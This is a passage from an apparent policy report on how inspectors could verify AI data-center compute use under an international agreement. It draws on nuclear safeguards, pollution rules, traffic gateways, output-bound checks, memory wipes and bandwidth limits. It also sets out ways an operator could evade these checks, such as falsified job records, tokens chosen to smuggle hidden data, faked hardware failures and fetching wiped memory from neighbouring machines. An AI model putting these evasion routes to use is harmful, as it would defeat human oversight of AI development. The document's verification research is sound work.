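The result depends heavily on the measurement error, so inspectors need good evidence for the figure they use. The IAEA has expected values for nuclear plants, based on operating experience from the 1970s. They range from 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment to 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing, and reach 25 percent for separate waste stores. Data centers have no such list, and the 1 and 3 percent used here are both assumptions. The known programs that inspectors run to test their ledger would also let them estimate the real figure.

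Inspectors should also find out whether the error is random or systematic. Random errors tend to cancel. If each of the site's 2,040 nodes had its own meter, and each meter's monthly total were off by a random 5 percent, the error in the site's total would be only about 0.1 percent. A systematic error, such as a shared calibration fault that made every meter read 3 percent high, would make the total 3 percent high too. A large error in a site's total therefore probably has one or two common causes, such as a badly chosen threshold between idle and active chips, and inspectors may be able to correct it.

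### Testing each part of the gap

Dividing the whole gap by the error in all the site's hours is too lenient a test. Most of that error comes from the 10.1 million hours allocated to jobs, which add nothing to the gap once inspectors have matched activity node by node. Nuclear inspectors sort material into groups of similar items before measuring it, and the ledger's categories can be used the same way. The table applies the 3 percent error to each category separately.

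| Category | Total hours | Unexplained hours | One standard error | Unexplained hours in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 345,600 | 17,280 | 10,368 | 1.7 |
| Maintenance | 460,800 | 149,760 | 13,824 | 10.8 |
| Idle | 576,000 | 11,520 | 17,280 | 0.7 |
| Not in Slurm | 230,400 | 207,360 | 6,912 | 30.0 |

Meter error could plausibly account for the unexplained hours on idle nodes and perhaps for those on nodes that were down, which together come to 28,800 hours. It can't account for the other 357,120 hours, even with the less accurate meters. Forty nodes that draw full power for most of a month are computing, whatever the error in the site's total.

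Ruling out noise doesn't prove a violation, because an honest operator that ran a chatbot on those 40 nodes and never declared them would produce the same figures. But inspectors now know which nodes to ask about.

### How large a gap matters

Even a gap that is certainly real may be too small to matter. The 385,920 hours are equivalent to 536 accelerators working all month. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3, a language model it released in December 2024, took 2.788 million GPU-hours. If the gap stayed the same each month, the unexplained hours would add up to that figure in a little over seven months, and to 2.88 million, the low end of "large-scale", in about seven and a half.

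DeepSeek's figure is only a historical comparison, because it leaves out the company's earlier experiments and newer chips can do more work in an hour. To compare across chips, inspectors can convert hours into operations. At the peak rate and 50 percent efficiency assumed for the example model with 50 billion active parameters, the gap could supply about 7 × 10^23 operations, or 23 percent of that model's training. If the gap were the same each month, an operator could train such a model in a little over four months on these assumptions.

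Experts may disagree about the threshold for judging a gap. The IAEA judges quantities of nuclear material against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. A paper published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center calls the agency's values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium technically indefensible and supports cutting them by a factor of about eight. Cutting the large-scale threshold by the same factor would lower it to 360,000 accelerator-hours, less than the site's gap for a single month.

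A threshold in accelerator-hours may also become outdated. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that better algorithms could rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve. If the computing needed for a dangerous model halved every year, an agreement would have to halve its tolerance for unexplained hours every year too.

### Adding up small gaps

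Suppose an operator keeps its undeclared work to 100,000 accelerator-hours a month. With a 1 percent measurement error, that is 0.85 standard errors. No single month would look unusual, but over 29 months the hours would add up to a large-scale violation.

The IAEA deals with this by adding up the material unaccounted for (MUF) over successive periods. If each month's error is random and independent, the sum of the gaps grows faster than its standard error, which grows only with the square root of the number of months. A gap of 100,000 hours a month would add up to 600,000 hours after six months, or 2.1 standard errors, and to 1.3 million hours after 13 months, or 3.1 standard errors. The operator would then still be less than halfway to the large-scale threshold.

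Adding up the unexplained hours over a longer period doesn't help if the error is systematic, because the standard error then grows as fast as the sum. The gap stays at 0.85 standard errors however long inspectors count.

Inspectors should also add up gaps across sites. Ten sites of this size that each hid 100,000 hours a month would together pass the large-scale threshold in the third month. If the sites' errors were independent, the combined gap would be 2.7 standard errors after one month and 3.8 after two. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that companies will be able to train large models across scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones. Under that assumption, giving each site a separate allowance would be risky, because a Prover could combine the allowances to train one model.

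The IAEA also warns about people who exploit the accounting itself. Three of the methods it describes have close counterparts in a data center:

- A plant can remove material, enter the loss honestly and rely on measurement error to make it look normal. An operator could likewise run unlogged work and leave the hours unexplained, as long as they stayed below the alarm threshold.
- A plant can adjust the MUF with entries that inspectors don't verify, such as losses to waste. An operator could do the same with vague entries for maintenance or testing.
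- A plant can remove material and leave it in the books. The nearest equivalent is a false job record that covers hidden work, which keeps the number of unexplained hours at zero.

A running total of unexplained hours catches unlogged work that an operator doesn't account for, but the operator can keep hidden hours out of the total by writing vague maintenance entries or false job records.

### Asking the operator

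Inspectors should start with the explanations that are easiest to check, by asking for archived Kubernetes history for the 40 nodes missing from Slurm and test results for the 260 active maintenance nodes that had none on file.

Inspectors have to name the nodes and dates in each request, or the operator can't search its files. But an operator that knew exactly what the meters had recorded could fabricate documents to fit. Inspectors can reduce this risk by holding back some details, such as the minute when a node's power rose, and then checking whether the documents match them. Records whose hashes the operator handed over before the request are stronger evidence than a spreadsheet produced a week after it.

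Suppose the operator finds Kubernetes history for 32 of the 40 nodes, which accounts for 165,888 hours, and test results for 200 of the 260, which account for another 115,200. The gap falls to 104,832 hours. At a 1 percent error, that is 0.9 standard errors, so by that measure the rest could be noise.

However, eight of the remaining nodes were active for 90 percent of the month with no record of any kind, using 41,472 accelerator-hours. At that rate they would take nearly six years to reach the large-scale threshold, so the amount of computing doesn't make them urgent. Inspectors should still visit them, because someone decided to keep them busy outside every scheduler and may have done the same at other sites.

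A targeted visit should follow the request quickly, before staff can replace the disks or move the servers. Inspectors can check serial numbers, trace the network cables to see which machines the eight nodes exchange data with, and find out whether the program is still running. If they doubt their original hardware count, they may have to repeat it. Baker and colleagues cite the IAEA's practice of responding to some ambiguous findings with a new physical inventory of the whole facility, which is slow and expensive.

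### Interviewing cluster staff

Some explanations exist only in people's memories. Baker and colleagues list the employees who would know about undeclared use of a known cluster:

- researchers and engineers who worked on the undeclared project, or who altered a permitted one to hide it;
- officials who ordered or coordinated it;
- anyone who tampered with the monitoring;
- staff who manage the cluster.

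A secret data center would also involve builders, suppliers and accountants, so a Prover that hides work in a declared cluster has fewer people to keep quiet.

Inspectors can start with the cluster staff, who may have noticed something without taking part in it. A technician might know who reports faults on the eight nodes, or who asked for them to be kept out of Slurm. Inspectors should interview staff separately and compare their answers with each other, the door logs and the repair tickets.

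The Prover might send impostors or people who know nothing. Baker and colleagues discuss this problem for whistleblower programs, and their suggestions would suit interviews too. The Verifier can check people's identities from publications and social media, test whether they know what their job requires, and ask whether the number of staff is normal for such a site. All meetings should last the same length of time, so that the employer can't identify an informant by how long they spent with inspectors. Both sides can agree in advance which subjects are open to questions and forbid the transfer of models, data or code.

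Interviews are simple and have precedents, but Baker and colleagues think it is unclear how well they work, because that depends on how well accomplices can lie. Better lie detection might help, though they warn that governments could abuse it. Interviews are probably most useful for finding other evidence. If a technician says that the eight nodes served a particular customer, inspectors can ask that customer for its invoices.

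### Escalation

Baker and colleagues set out five responses to ambiguous findings, in increasing order of severity:

1. **Requests for clarification.** A permanent commission of experts from both sides, like those in arms control, could settle many questions quietly.
2. **A focused investigation.** Inspectors apply their usual methods more intensively to the suspicious site, activity or employees, for example by sampling more chips. The cost gives the Prover a reason to keep good records.
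3. **More intrusive verification.** Compliance tests that normally give only a yes or no could reveal more detail. More people could also examine the Prover's declarations, starting with its own employees and ending, in a serious case, with inspectors reading its code.
4. **A precautionary pause.** The Verifier could demand that the Prover turn off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.
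5. **Partial penalties or threats.** The parties could impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability, to deter a Prover from building a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones.

For the eight nodes, the first two steps should be enough. Turning off the whole site for a week would lose 2.74 million accelerator-hours, about seven times the original gap. That makes sense only if inspectors suspect something dangerous is happening now, and it would stop only work on declared clusters. Pausing just the unexplained nodes would lose very little computing time, and inspectors could ask for it early on.

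### South Africa's old records

Inspectors may have to judge a declaration years after the activity it covers. The IAEA did this in South Africa, which had produced enriched uranium since the 1970s and concluded a comprehensive safeguards agreement in September 1991. South Africa then submitted a list of its nuclear material, and the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the list was complete.

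According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), South Africa first offered inspectors only the operating records of a closed pilot enrichment plant. The inspectors considered these insufficient. South Africa then added the plant's accounts and its electricity consumption since 1980, along with records of a second plant and of imports. Safeguards agreements required operators to keep records for only five years, but many of the records South Africa provided went back to the mid-1970s. A speaker in training material from PNNL, an American national laboratory, says the assessment was possible only because South Africa had kept these records.

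According to an article in the IAEA Bulletin (1995), the inspectors first compared the declared stock with the amounts that South Africa had produced, imported and used, and these agreed. They then calculated a balance for uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. An enrichment plant divides uranium into an enriched part and a depleted part, which together should contain as much uranium-235 as went in. The figures didn't balance at either plant, which could mean that some uranium-235 was missing.

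Poor measurement was a plausible cause. The pilot plant had accounted carefully for its enriched uranium but had no formal program to control the measurement of depleted uranium, which its managers considered worth little. Data centers may have a similar weakness, because operators bill customers for jobs and have less reason to keep exact records of idle time and tests.

The inspectors also checked how much the pilot plant could have produced. Its electricity use, equipment availability, operating settings and product registers were consistent with each other and with the declared output. The inspectors checked these records mostly at random, but looked closely at periods when production had fluctuated. In 1992 the IAEA reported finding no evidence that the declared inventory was incomplete.

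The work continued for another year. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that inspectors made four more visits and examined many thousands of records, including technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the pilot plant. This greatly reduced the plant's discrepancy, and the agency concluded that the declared highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have made. The second plant's discrepancy was still unresolved, but the inspectors had given it lower priority because that plant was designed to make only low enriched uranium, in effect judging the gap by what someone could do with the material.

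The case also shows that a consistent set of accounts can leave out a lot. In 1992, inspectors visited Vastrap, a military target range in the Kalahari Desert, and found no evidence of nuclear tests. In March 1993, South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and later given them up. The IAEA's 1993 report states that South Africa had completed two nuclear test shafts at Vastrap in 1976 and 1977 and then abandoned the site. The uranium from the weapons was already back in the declared stock, so inspectors couldn't learn its earlier purpose from the balance of material.

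Data center inspectors would have some of the same advantages if they could get old electricity bills, repair tickets and job logs, since many of these would date from before anyone expected an inspection. But South Africa had already dismantled its weapons and gave inspectors access to every place they asked to see. A government with a hidden training run in progress would probably cooperate much less.

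Outsiders may also have to trust the inspectors. South Africa refused to publish how much highly enriched uranium it had, so Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimated its production independently. Companies and governments would probably want to keep their computing totals secret too.

### Counting missing time against the operator

An operator shouldn't gain by losing its records or unplugging a meter. American pollution rules address this problem at power plants, where monitors continuously measure emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2021) explains that plants must fill gaps in their data with estimates. The longer or more frequent the gaps, the more likely the estimates are to be too high. Emissions count toward a plant's obligations under trading programs, so the risk of overestimates gives plants an incentive to keep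 their monitors working.

The table summarizes the rule for sulfur dioxide in the eCFR's *§ 75.33 Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, as of August 2026.

| Monitor availability | Length of the gap | Value for each missing hour |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours just before and after the gap |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average, or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours if higher |
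| 90% to under 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours just before and after the gap |
| 90% to under 95% | Over 8 hours | That average, or the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours if higher |
| 80% to under 90% | Any | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours |
| Under 80% | Any | Maximum potential concentration |

An AI agreement couldn't simply copy these values. A power plant emits sulfur dioxide whenever it burns coal, while an accelerator may be idle for days and then work at full speed. If a supposedly idle node had been active in 2 percent of its recorded hours, the 90th and 95th percentiles of its activity would both be zero. An operator could then disconnect the node's meter for 72 hours in a 30-day month, keep the meter's availability at 90 percent and report no activity for the gap. On 100 nodes with eight accelerators each, that could hide 57,600 accelerator-hours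 a month.

A stricter rule would count an hour as active if it had neither a meter reading nor a job record. It would then treat all active hours that the operator couldn't explain as restricted use, such as large-scale training. Inspectors wouldn't need to prove what the operator had done, and the operator would gain nothing by delaying its answers. This count also can't understate the hours involved, because an accelerator can't be active for more than 60 minutes in an hour.

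The main objection is that honest operators would be penalized for ordinary failures, such as losing records in a software fault or being hacked by intruders mining cryptocurrency. The pollution rule is tolerable partly because a plant with poor data only has to report more emissions, and nobody treats the substitute figure as proof that it broke the law. Accusing a government of violating a treaty is much more serious. It would be safer to deduct the unexplained hours from the operator's future computing allowance, or to use them to trigger a focused investigation.

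The pollution rule also allows other evidence. A plant with equipment that removes sulfur dioxide can often report a lower value if it shows that the equipment was working during the gap. Similarly, an operator could avoid the charge for missing readings if intact seals or the chips' own energy totals showed that the nodes had been idle.

An agreement would probably have to allow a small number of unexplained hours at each site, but these allowances could add up. One percent of this site's capacity is about 1.4 million accelerator-hours a year. Three such sites would have a combined allowance of about 4.2 million, enough for a large-scale violation. A national limit, divided among the sites, would prevent this.

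### Legal powers of inspection

No treaty in force gives international inspectors the right to carry out these steps at AI data centers, and no law from 2025 or 2026 appears to let outside inspectors demand a full reconciliation of accelerators and job logs. The Chip Security Act, an American bill, concerns the location of exported chips rather than what their owners run on them. The draft treaty that researchers propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would establish international monitoring of chips and their use, but no government has adopted it.

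New legal powers wouldn't be enough without better technology. Harack and colleagues judge that countries couldn't verify compliance with rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would require special verification hardware in data centers, and a separate data center that both sides had checked and could use for confidential calculations.

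The requests for records, visits and interviews need much less technology, so an agreement could provide for them sooner. In the South African case, inspectors benefited from records that South Africa had no duty to keep, but they never saw the shipping documents for some imported uranium because the government wanted to protect its suppliers' identities. The case suggests that an AI agreement should specify in advance how long operators must keep job logs and meter readings, which staff inspectors may interview and how soon inspectors may enter a site.

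It should also specify what happens if an operator refuses. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear inspections, or define the refusal itself as a breach. Without such a clause, an operator with something to hide on the eight nodes would do better to withhold its records than to risk handing over false ones.

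## Checks that do not depend on a job log

An operator can withhold its job log, or hand over one that covers only some of its machines. Several proposed checks would work without a job log. Inspectors would control what enters and leaves a group of accelerators, or test what the accelerators hold in memory. So far, researchers have only tried these methods on small setups or studied them in theory.

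### Recording everything that crosses the boundary

Hidden work is usually of little use to a Prover if its results never leave the data center, so Cankaya and colleagues propose recording all traffic between the data center and the outside world. The Verifier wouldn't need to know how many schedulers the site has, because a node not listed in Slurm would send its results over the same cables as every other node.

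Their design places a gateway on those cables. For a chatbot's answer on its way to a customer, it would work like this:

1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could hide a message, using random numbers that the two sides generated jointly. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them can't carry a message.
2. The gateway computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hash to the Verifier. A glass splitter gives the Prover a copy of that signal, so the Prover can check that nothing else is leaving. The Prover stores the full contents.
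3. Later, the Verifier picks hashes at random, and the Prover delivers the contents behind them to a closed facility.
4. Computers in the facility repeat the declared work and compare the result with the recorded traffic.

If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 percent chance of hitting at least one, by the same formula as for sampling rack positions. The number of challenges needed doesn't grow with the size of the site. But a Prover that falsified only one record in 100,000 would escape detection about 97 percent of the time, so the method suits large violations better than small ones.

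Storage is affordable even if the data is packed inefficiently. Cankaya and colleagues consider 100,000 GPUs that produce 200 million tokens a second, with each token in its own 200-byte message. The Prover would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year on hard drives costing roughly €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. Putting several tokens in each message would greatly reduce the storage needed.

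Nobody has built the gateway yet, but its parts are on sale, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of similar devices to record and timestamp trades. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits a second.

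The gateway blocks the export of results but, as Cankaya and colleagues state, doesn't directly prevent the hidden work. A Prover could train a forbidden model on unlogged nodes and leave it on a disk inside the building, and the traffic records would show nothing unusual. If the agreement bans the training itself, the Prover has already violated it. Some results are also very small. A hidden simulation might only need to output which of two designs works better, which takes one bit.

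The method also relies on the gateway being the only way for data to leave. Guards and sensors would have to stop people from carrying disks out and detect signals sent by radio or over power lines. The design does not cover undeclared hardware elsewhere.

### Re-running a sample

The recorded traffic is useful only if the Verifier can tell whether the declared work would have produced it. Exact repetition is harder than it sounds, because chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya, in a separate working paper, lists what a Prover would have to record so that another computer could reproduce the rounding:

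- the model of chip;
- the exact weights of the AI model;
- how the operator divided the model among its chips;
- the software versions;
- the batch size, meaning how many requests the chips processed together.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment while a site serves a model. Cankaya has demonstrated exact reproduction for a model with 4 billion parameters, using an emulator that is not yet optimized for speed.

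The re-running facility would hold the Prover's most valuable secrets, so Cankaya proposes putting it inside the Prover's own data center, cut off from other networks. It would contain at least three small clusters, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. A verdict would leave the facility only if the clusters agreed.

In each cluster, ordinary AI chips do the heavy calculation and a much simpler computer compares the results. The AI chips receive the inputs but not the Prover's claimed output, so a compromised chip can't just return the expected answer.

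If the Prover can't produce contents that match a hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the contents match but the re-run gives a different output, the Prover may have lied about the work, or there may have been a technical fault, so inspectors would have to investigate.

Re-running recorded work can also help show that a log is complete. Cankaya and colleagues argue that if enough records pass, the Prover wouldn't have had the spare computing capacity for hidden work. This is convincing only if the recorded work uses most of the hardware's capacity. Suppose 10,000 accelerators could each generate 2,000 tokens a second with the declared model, but the recorded traffic averages 800 tokens a second per accelerator. The verified work would account for 40 percent of the site's capacity, and the rest could have been idle or running something else. Inspectors would still need activity measurements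 to tell which.

Training is harder to check at the boundary because a run can last for weeks and send out very little data. The Verifier would need either to put a whole training cluster behind one gateway and re-run parts of the training, or to tap the much faster networks inside the cluster. Cankaya expects those networks to carry so much data that taps could record only random samples.

### Bounding what outputs can hide

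A Prover could also hide results inside ordinary answers. Language models usually pick each token at random from several likely ones, so the Prover could instead pick tokens in a pattern that encodes the results.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposes a way to limit how much unexplained information can leave the Prover's computers. All traffic from those computers passes through a device that records cryptographic commitments to it. The Verifier periodically picks an output, and the Prover has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. The more accurate the prediction, the less hidden information the output can contain.

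Information theory gives a way to measure that room. If the re-run assigns probability *p* to the token that the Prover actually sent, the unexplained information in that token is:

**unexplained bits = log₂(1/p)**

A token that the re-run predicts with 99 percent probability carries about 0.014 unexplained bits. If the re-run gives all 151,936 possible tokens equal probability, each one can carry about 17 bits.

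Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) address much the same problem in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, which aims to stop thieves from smuggling a company's model weights out through its chatbot. In their measurements on a model with 30 billion parameters, their method limited the hidden information to less than 0.5 percent of the maximum, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. The method works because a model's output is almost fully determined once the Verifier knows the seed, the number that sets its random choices.

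Cankaya and colleagues convert this bound to about 0.1 bits per token. That would still let a lot of data out of a large site. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the Prover could smuggle out 40 megabits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. With 10,000 GPUs, the same transfer would take about 46 days. Both estimates assume that every GPU is fully busy and that the Prover controls all the outputs.

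Exact reproduction would close most of this gap. Cankaya and colleagues point to software, released by DeepSeek in 2026, that gives identical results at any batch size, apparently with little loss of speed. A Prover could still signal by faking hardware failures partway through answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would carry about one kilobit a day at the larger site, which is far too little to send a model but enough for a short message.

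The ICML proposal offers three ways to re-run the work confidentially. The Prover could do it inside an enclosure that the Verifier controls, or the Verifier could do it inside one that the Prover controls. Or the Prover could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation gave a particular result but does not reveal the computation's private inputs.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for a shared facility, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proving as several orders of magnitude slower than the computation itself. AI chips are built for low-precision multiplication, whereas proofs need exact arithmetic on very large integers and must account for every intermediate value. Proving one small fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, although one GPU can do this by handling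 one layer at a time.

Sampling makes the amount of computation more reasonable. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a calculation over 2,048 tokens by a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 3,200 proofs would take one A100 about 30 days, which is trivial for a large data center. The leading models are much bigger, though. These proofs also use integers, so they don't reproduce the rounding in the recorded traffic. Running an exact emulator inside a proof is an open problem.

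*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends sampled proofs to a 70-billion-parameter model. It also warns that 100 requests sharing one random sample give the Verifier one chance of catching a false result, rather than 100.

### Filling memory with random data

Every computation needs memory. If inspectors filled a machine's memory with random data and could confirm that the data stayed there, the machine would have almost no room for other work.

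*Notes on software based compute usage verification* describes a simple memory check. The Verifier sends enough random data to fill 99 percent of the machine's memory and asks for it back at the end of the period. In a stricter version, the Verifier keeps asking questions that the machine can answer in time only if the data is still in place. The paper identifies two loopholes: the Prover might move the data to a disk, or have the CPU answer while the GPU does something else.

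The author also doubts that software checks of this kind are needed, since inspectors can confirm that GPUs are idle by checking whether they are hot or by metering their power. Memory challenges may be more useful for erasing stored work. A hidden training run that lasts weeks has to keep its weights somewhere, so wiping all the memory in a cluster every few days would force the run to start again, unless the Prover had smuggled the weights out first.

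samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes first tests of such a wipe by Amodo Design, an engineering company. The Verifier sends a short seed, and the machine expands it into enough data to fill its memory. Each value is a hash of earlier values, so the machine can't produce it without first calculating the values it depends on. The Verifier then asks for randomly chosen values under a time limit.

The time limit must be too short for the machine to recalculate a value it has discarded. The tests assumed a limit of one millisecond. In that time, the server's processor could compute about 41,000 hashes. The engineers arranged the data so that recalculating a discarded value would take at least 65,536 hashes.

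A Prover could also fetch the missing data from somewhere else. The approximate reading times below come from Cankaya's working paper.

| Where the data is | Time to read it |
|---|---|
| The server's own memory | 70–200 nanoseconds |
| Another server's memory, over a fast network | 1–2 microseconds |
| A very fast solid-state drive | 3–6 microseconds |

All of these are far below one millisecond. The limit in Amodo's tests therefore stops a machine from recalculating the data, but not from fetching it from a neighboring machine. Cankaya estimates that the timing difference between local and remote memory would be about ten times the noise on a carefully tuned connection, but knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish them. Unless such a probe is shown to work, inspectors would have to disconnect the machines from each other or wipe them all at once.

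On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, the engineers erased more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached drive. They then measured speeds on a server with H200 GPUs and estimated that wiping the memory of one GB200 tray, a newer NVIDIA server, would take 43 minutes. These figures correct the original analysis, which left out part of the security requirement.

Disks take much longer to wipe. The drive tested was rated at 4,000 megabytes a second but slowed to well under 200 after the first 12 gigabytes. At that speed, wiping a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage could take more than 24 hours.

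At a site with 10,000 accelerators, a 43-minute shutdown loses about 7,200 accelerator-hours, and a 24-hour shutdown loses 240,000. If inspectors wiped the site every week, the shorter shutdown would take up 0.4 percent of the site's time and the longer one 14 percent. Operators might accept the shorter shutdown but would hardly accept the longer one, so a practical system probably needs to keep storage apart from the accelerators.

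Wiping a machine's memory will always leave some of it untouched, because the wiping software needs a little to run. samdorey expects this to be less than one gigabyte. If a full gigabyte survived on each of 1,250 nodes, together they could hold more than a terabyte, enough to store a large model. Network switches also have memory, and the engineers haven't yet worked out how to wipe it.

*TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) describes a timing test for a small device. The verifier compares the device's response times with a normal baseline and repeats the test when the result is unclear. Monfared and colleagues had an NVIDIA T4 GPU solve puzzles while it ran language models. The puzzles took longer when a model was running, and longest with the larger model, so a slow answer from a supposedly idle GPU could indicate other work. Their method can also identify the type of GPU that answered, but not the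 individual chip, so an identical unregistered GPU might answer for a registered one that was busy with hidden work.

Cankaya also mentions a forthcoming paper on "computational accounting", a method that fills all of a machine's memory and caches with the Verifier's data and tests random positions from across the network.

### Chips that sign their own records

Baker and colleagues consider signed certificates that would give each accelerator its own job log, regardless of which scheduler sent the work. Current chips can't keep such a log securely. According to Monfared and colleagues, even NVIDIA's H100 has no sealed log. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes some of the research still needed. Engineers would need a concise language for describing what many accelerators do together, and a way to check each step, for example by reading parts of a chip's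 memory and recalculating a sample of the results.

Rival governments would also have to trust the chips. Cankaya recommends that researchers put little effort into establishing that trust, because a manufacturer can hide a backdoor that is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

### Limits on traffic between groups of chips

Inspectors could also accept some unlogged computing and make it less useful for training. When a site trains a large model across many groups of chips, each group processes different data, and the groups must keep exchanging updates to the model. Groups that serve a finished model can work almost independently. A strict limit on traffic between groups would therefore block most large-scale training while allowing the site to serve customers.

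Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the difference in network traffic between training and serving DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Each training step produces about 1.34 terabytes of updates, so a site that completes a step every ten seconds would need to move more than 100 gigabytes a second in and out of each group of GPUs. A group of 72 GPUs serving the model would need about 1.4 megabytes a second.

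In tests on four GPUs, a limit of one megabyte a second would have kept training from finishing in a reasonable time. Text, image and video generation all stayed below the limit, though image generation came close, peaking at 700 kilobytes a second. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit, so operators would need an exception for that. The Verifier could require them to place the model on a trusted server first, where inspectors could check it.

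DiLoCo makes the limit less effective because it exchanges results only occasionally during training. At one megabyte a second, sending the data for the DiLoCo test run would take about 28 hours, compared with about 116 days without DiLoCo. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 this way would still be impractical. Even if the groups exchanged results only once every 500 steps, each exchange would take more than 15 days, after only 83 minutes of computing. Compression or better training methods could reduce the time spent on exchanges.

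Sarbakysh and Moskvin haven't tested reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating answers, or methods that change only a small part of a model. Both need less traffic. The limit also doesn't restrict training inside a single group, so the groups must be small. In 60 days, 72 accelerators provide 103,680 accelerator-hours, less than 4 percent of the 2.88 million at the low end of "large-scale". A group of 2,000 could reach that threshold on its own in the same time.

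Scher and Thiergart explain that these limits could help with compute accounting because inspectors don't have to know what a chip was doing if they can show that it couldn't have taken part in a large training run. In the worked ledger, 149,760 hours remained unexplained on 260 nodes under maintenance. If those nodes had been reliably limited in this way, inspectors could have ruled out most ways of training one large model across them, even without test results.

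Sarbakysh and Moskvin built their version with little money and a few weeks of work, but it isn't reliable enough for that. It runs as software on the Prover's machines, and they say an average developer could fake its readings. Amodo Design has prototyped limits enforced by separate network processors, which may be harder to tamper with.

### What an unregistered node could escape

Inspectors can apply these checks to a boundary or to individual machines, and that choice largely determines whether the checks would catch a node missing from every list.

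| Check | What it covers | Cost | Readiness | Would an unregistered node escape it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording and re-running traffic | Results that leave the site | Storage under 1% of a large site's cost, plus gateways and a re-running facility | A design based on parts already on sale | Not if all its connections pass through the gateway |
| Bounds on unexplained output | Results hidden inside permitted outputs | More re-running and detailed records of each batch | Measured for language models, but not at a whole site | Same as above |
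| Memory challenges | Work or stored data that needs memory when inspectors test | About 43 minutes of downtime, or over 24 hours with disks | Early tests on single machines | Yes, and it could store data for the machines under test |
| Chip-signed records | All work on chips with this feature | New security features or trusted software | Research | Yes, unless chips of its type lose functions when nobody confirms their records |
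| Limits on traffic between groups | Training across several groups | Low for software, higher for secure hardware | A prototype on four GPUs | Yes, if it has a cable that bypasses the limit |
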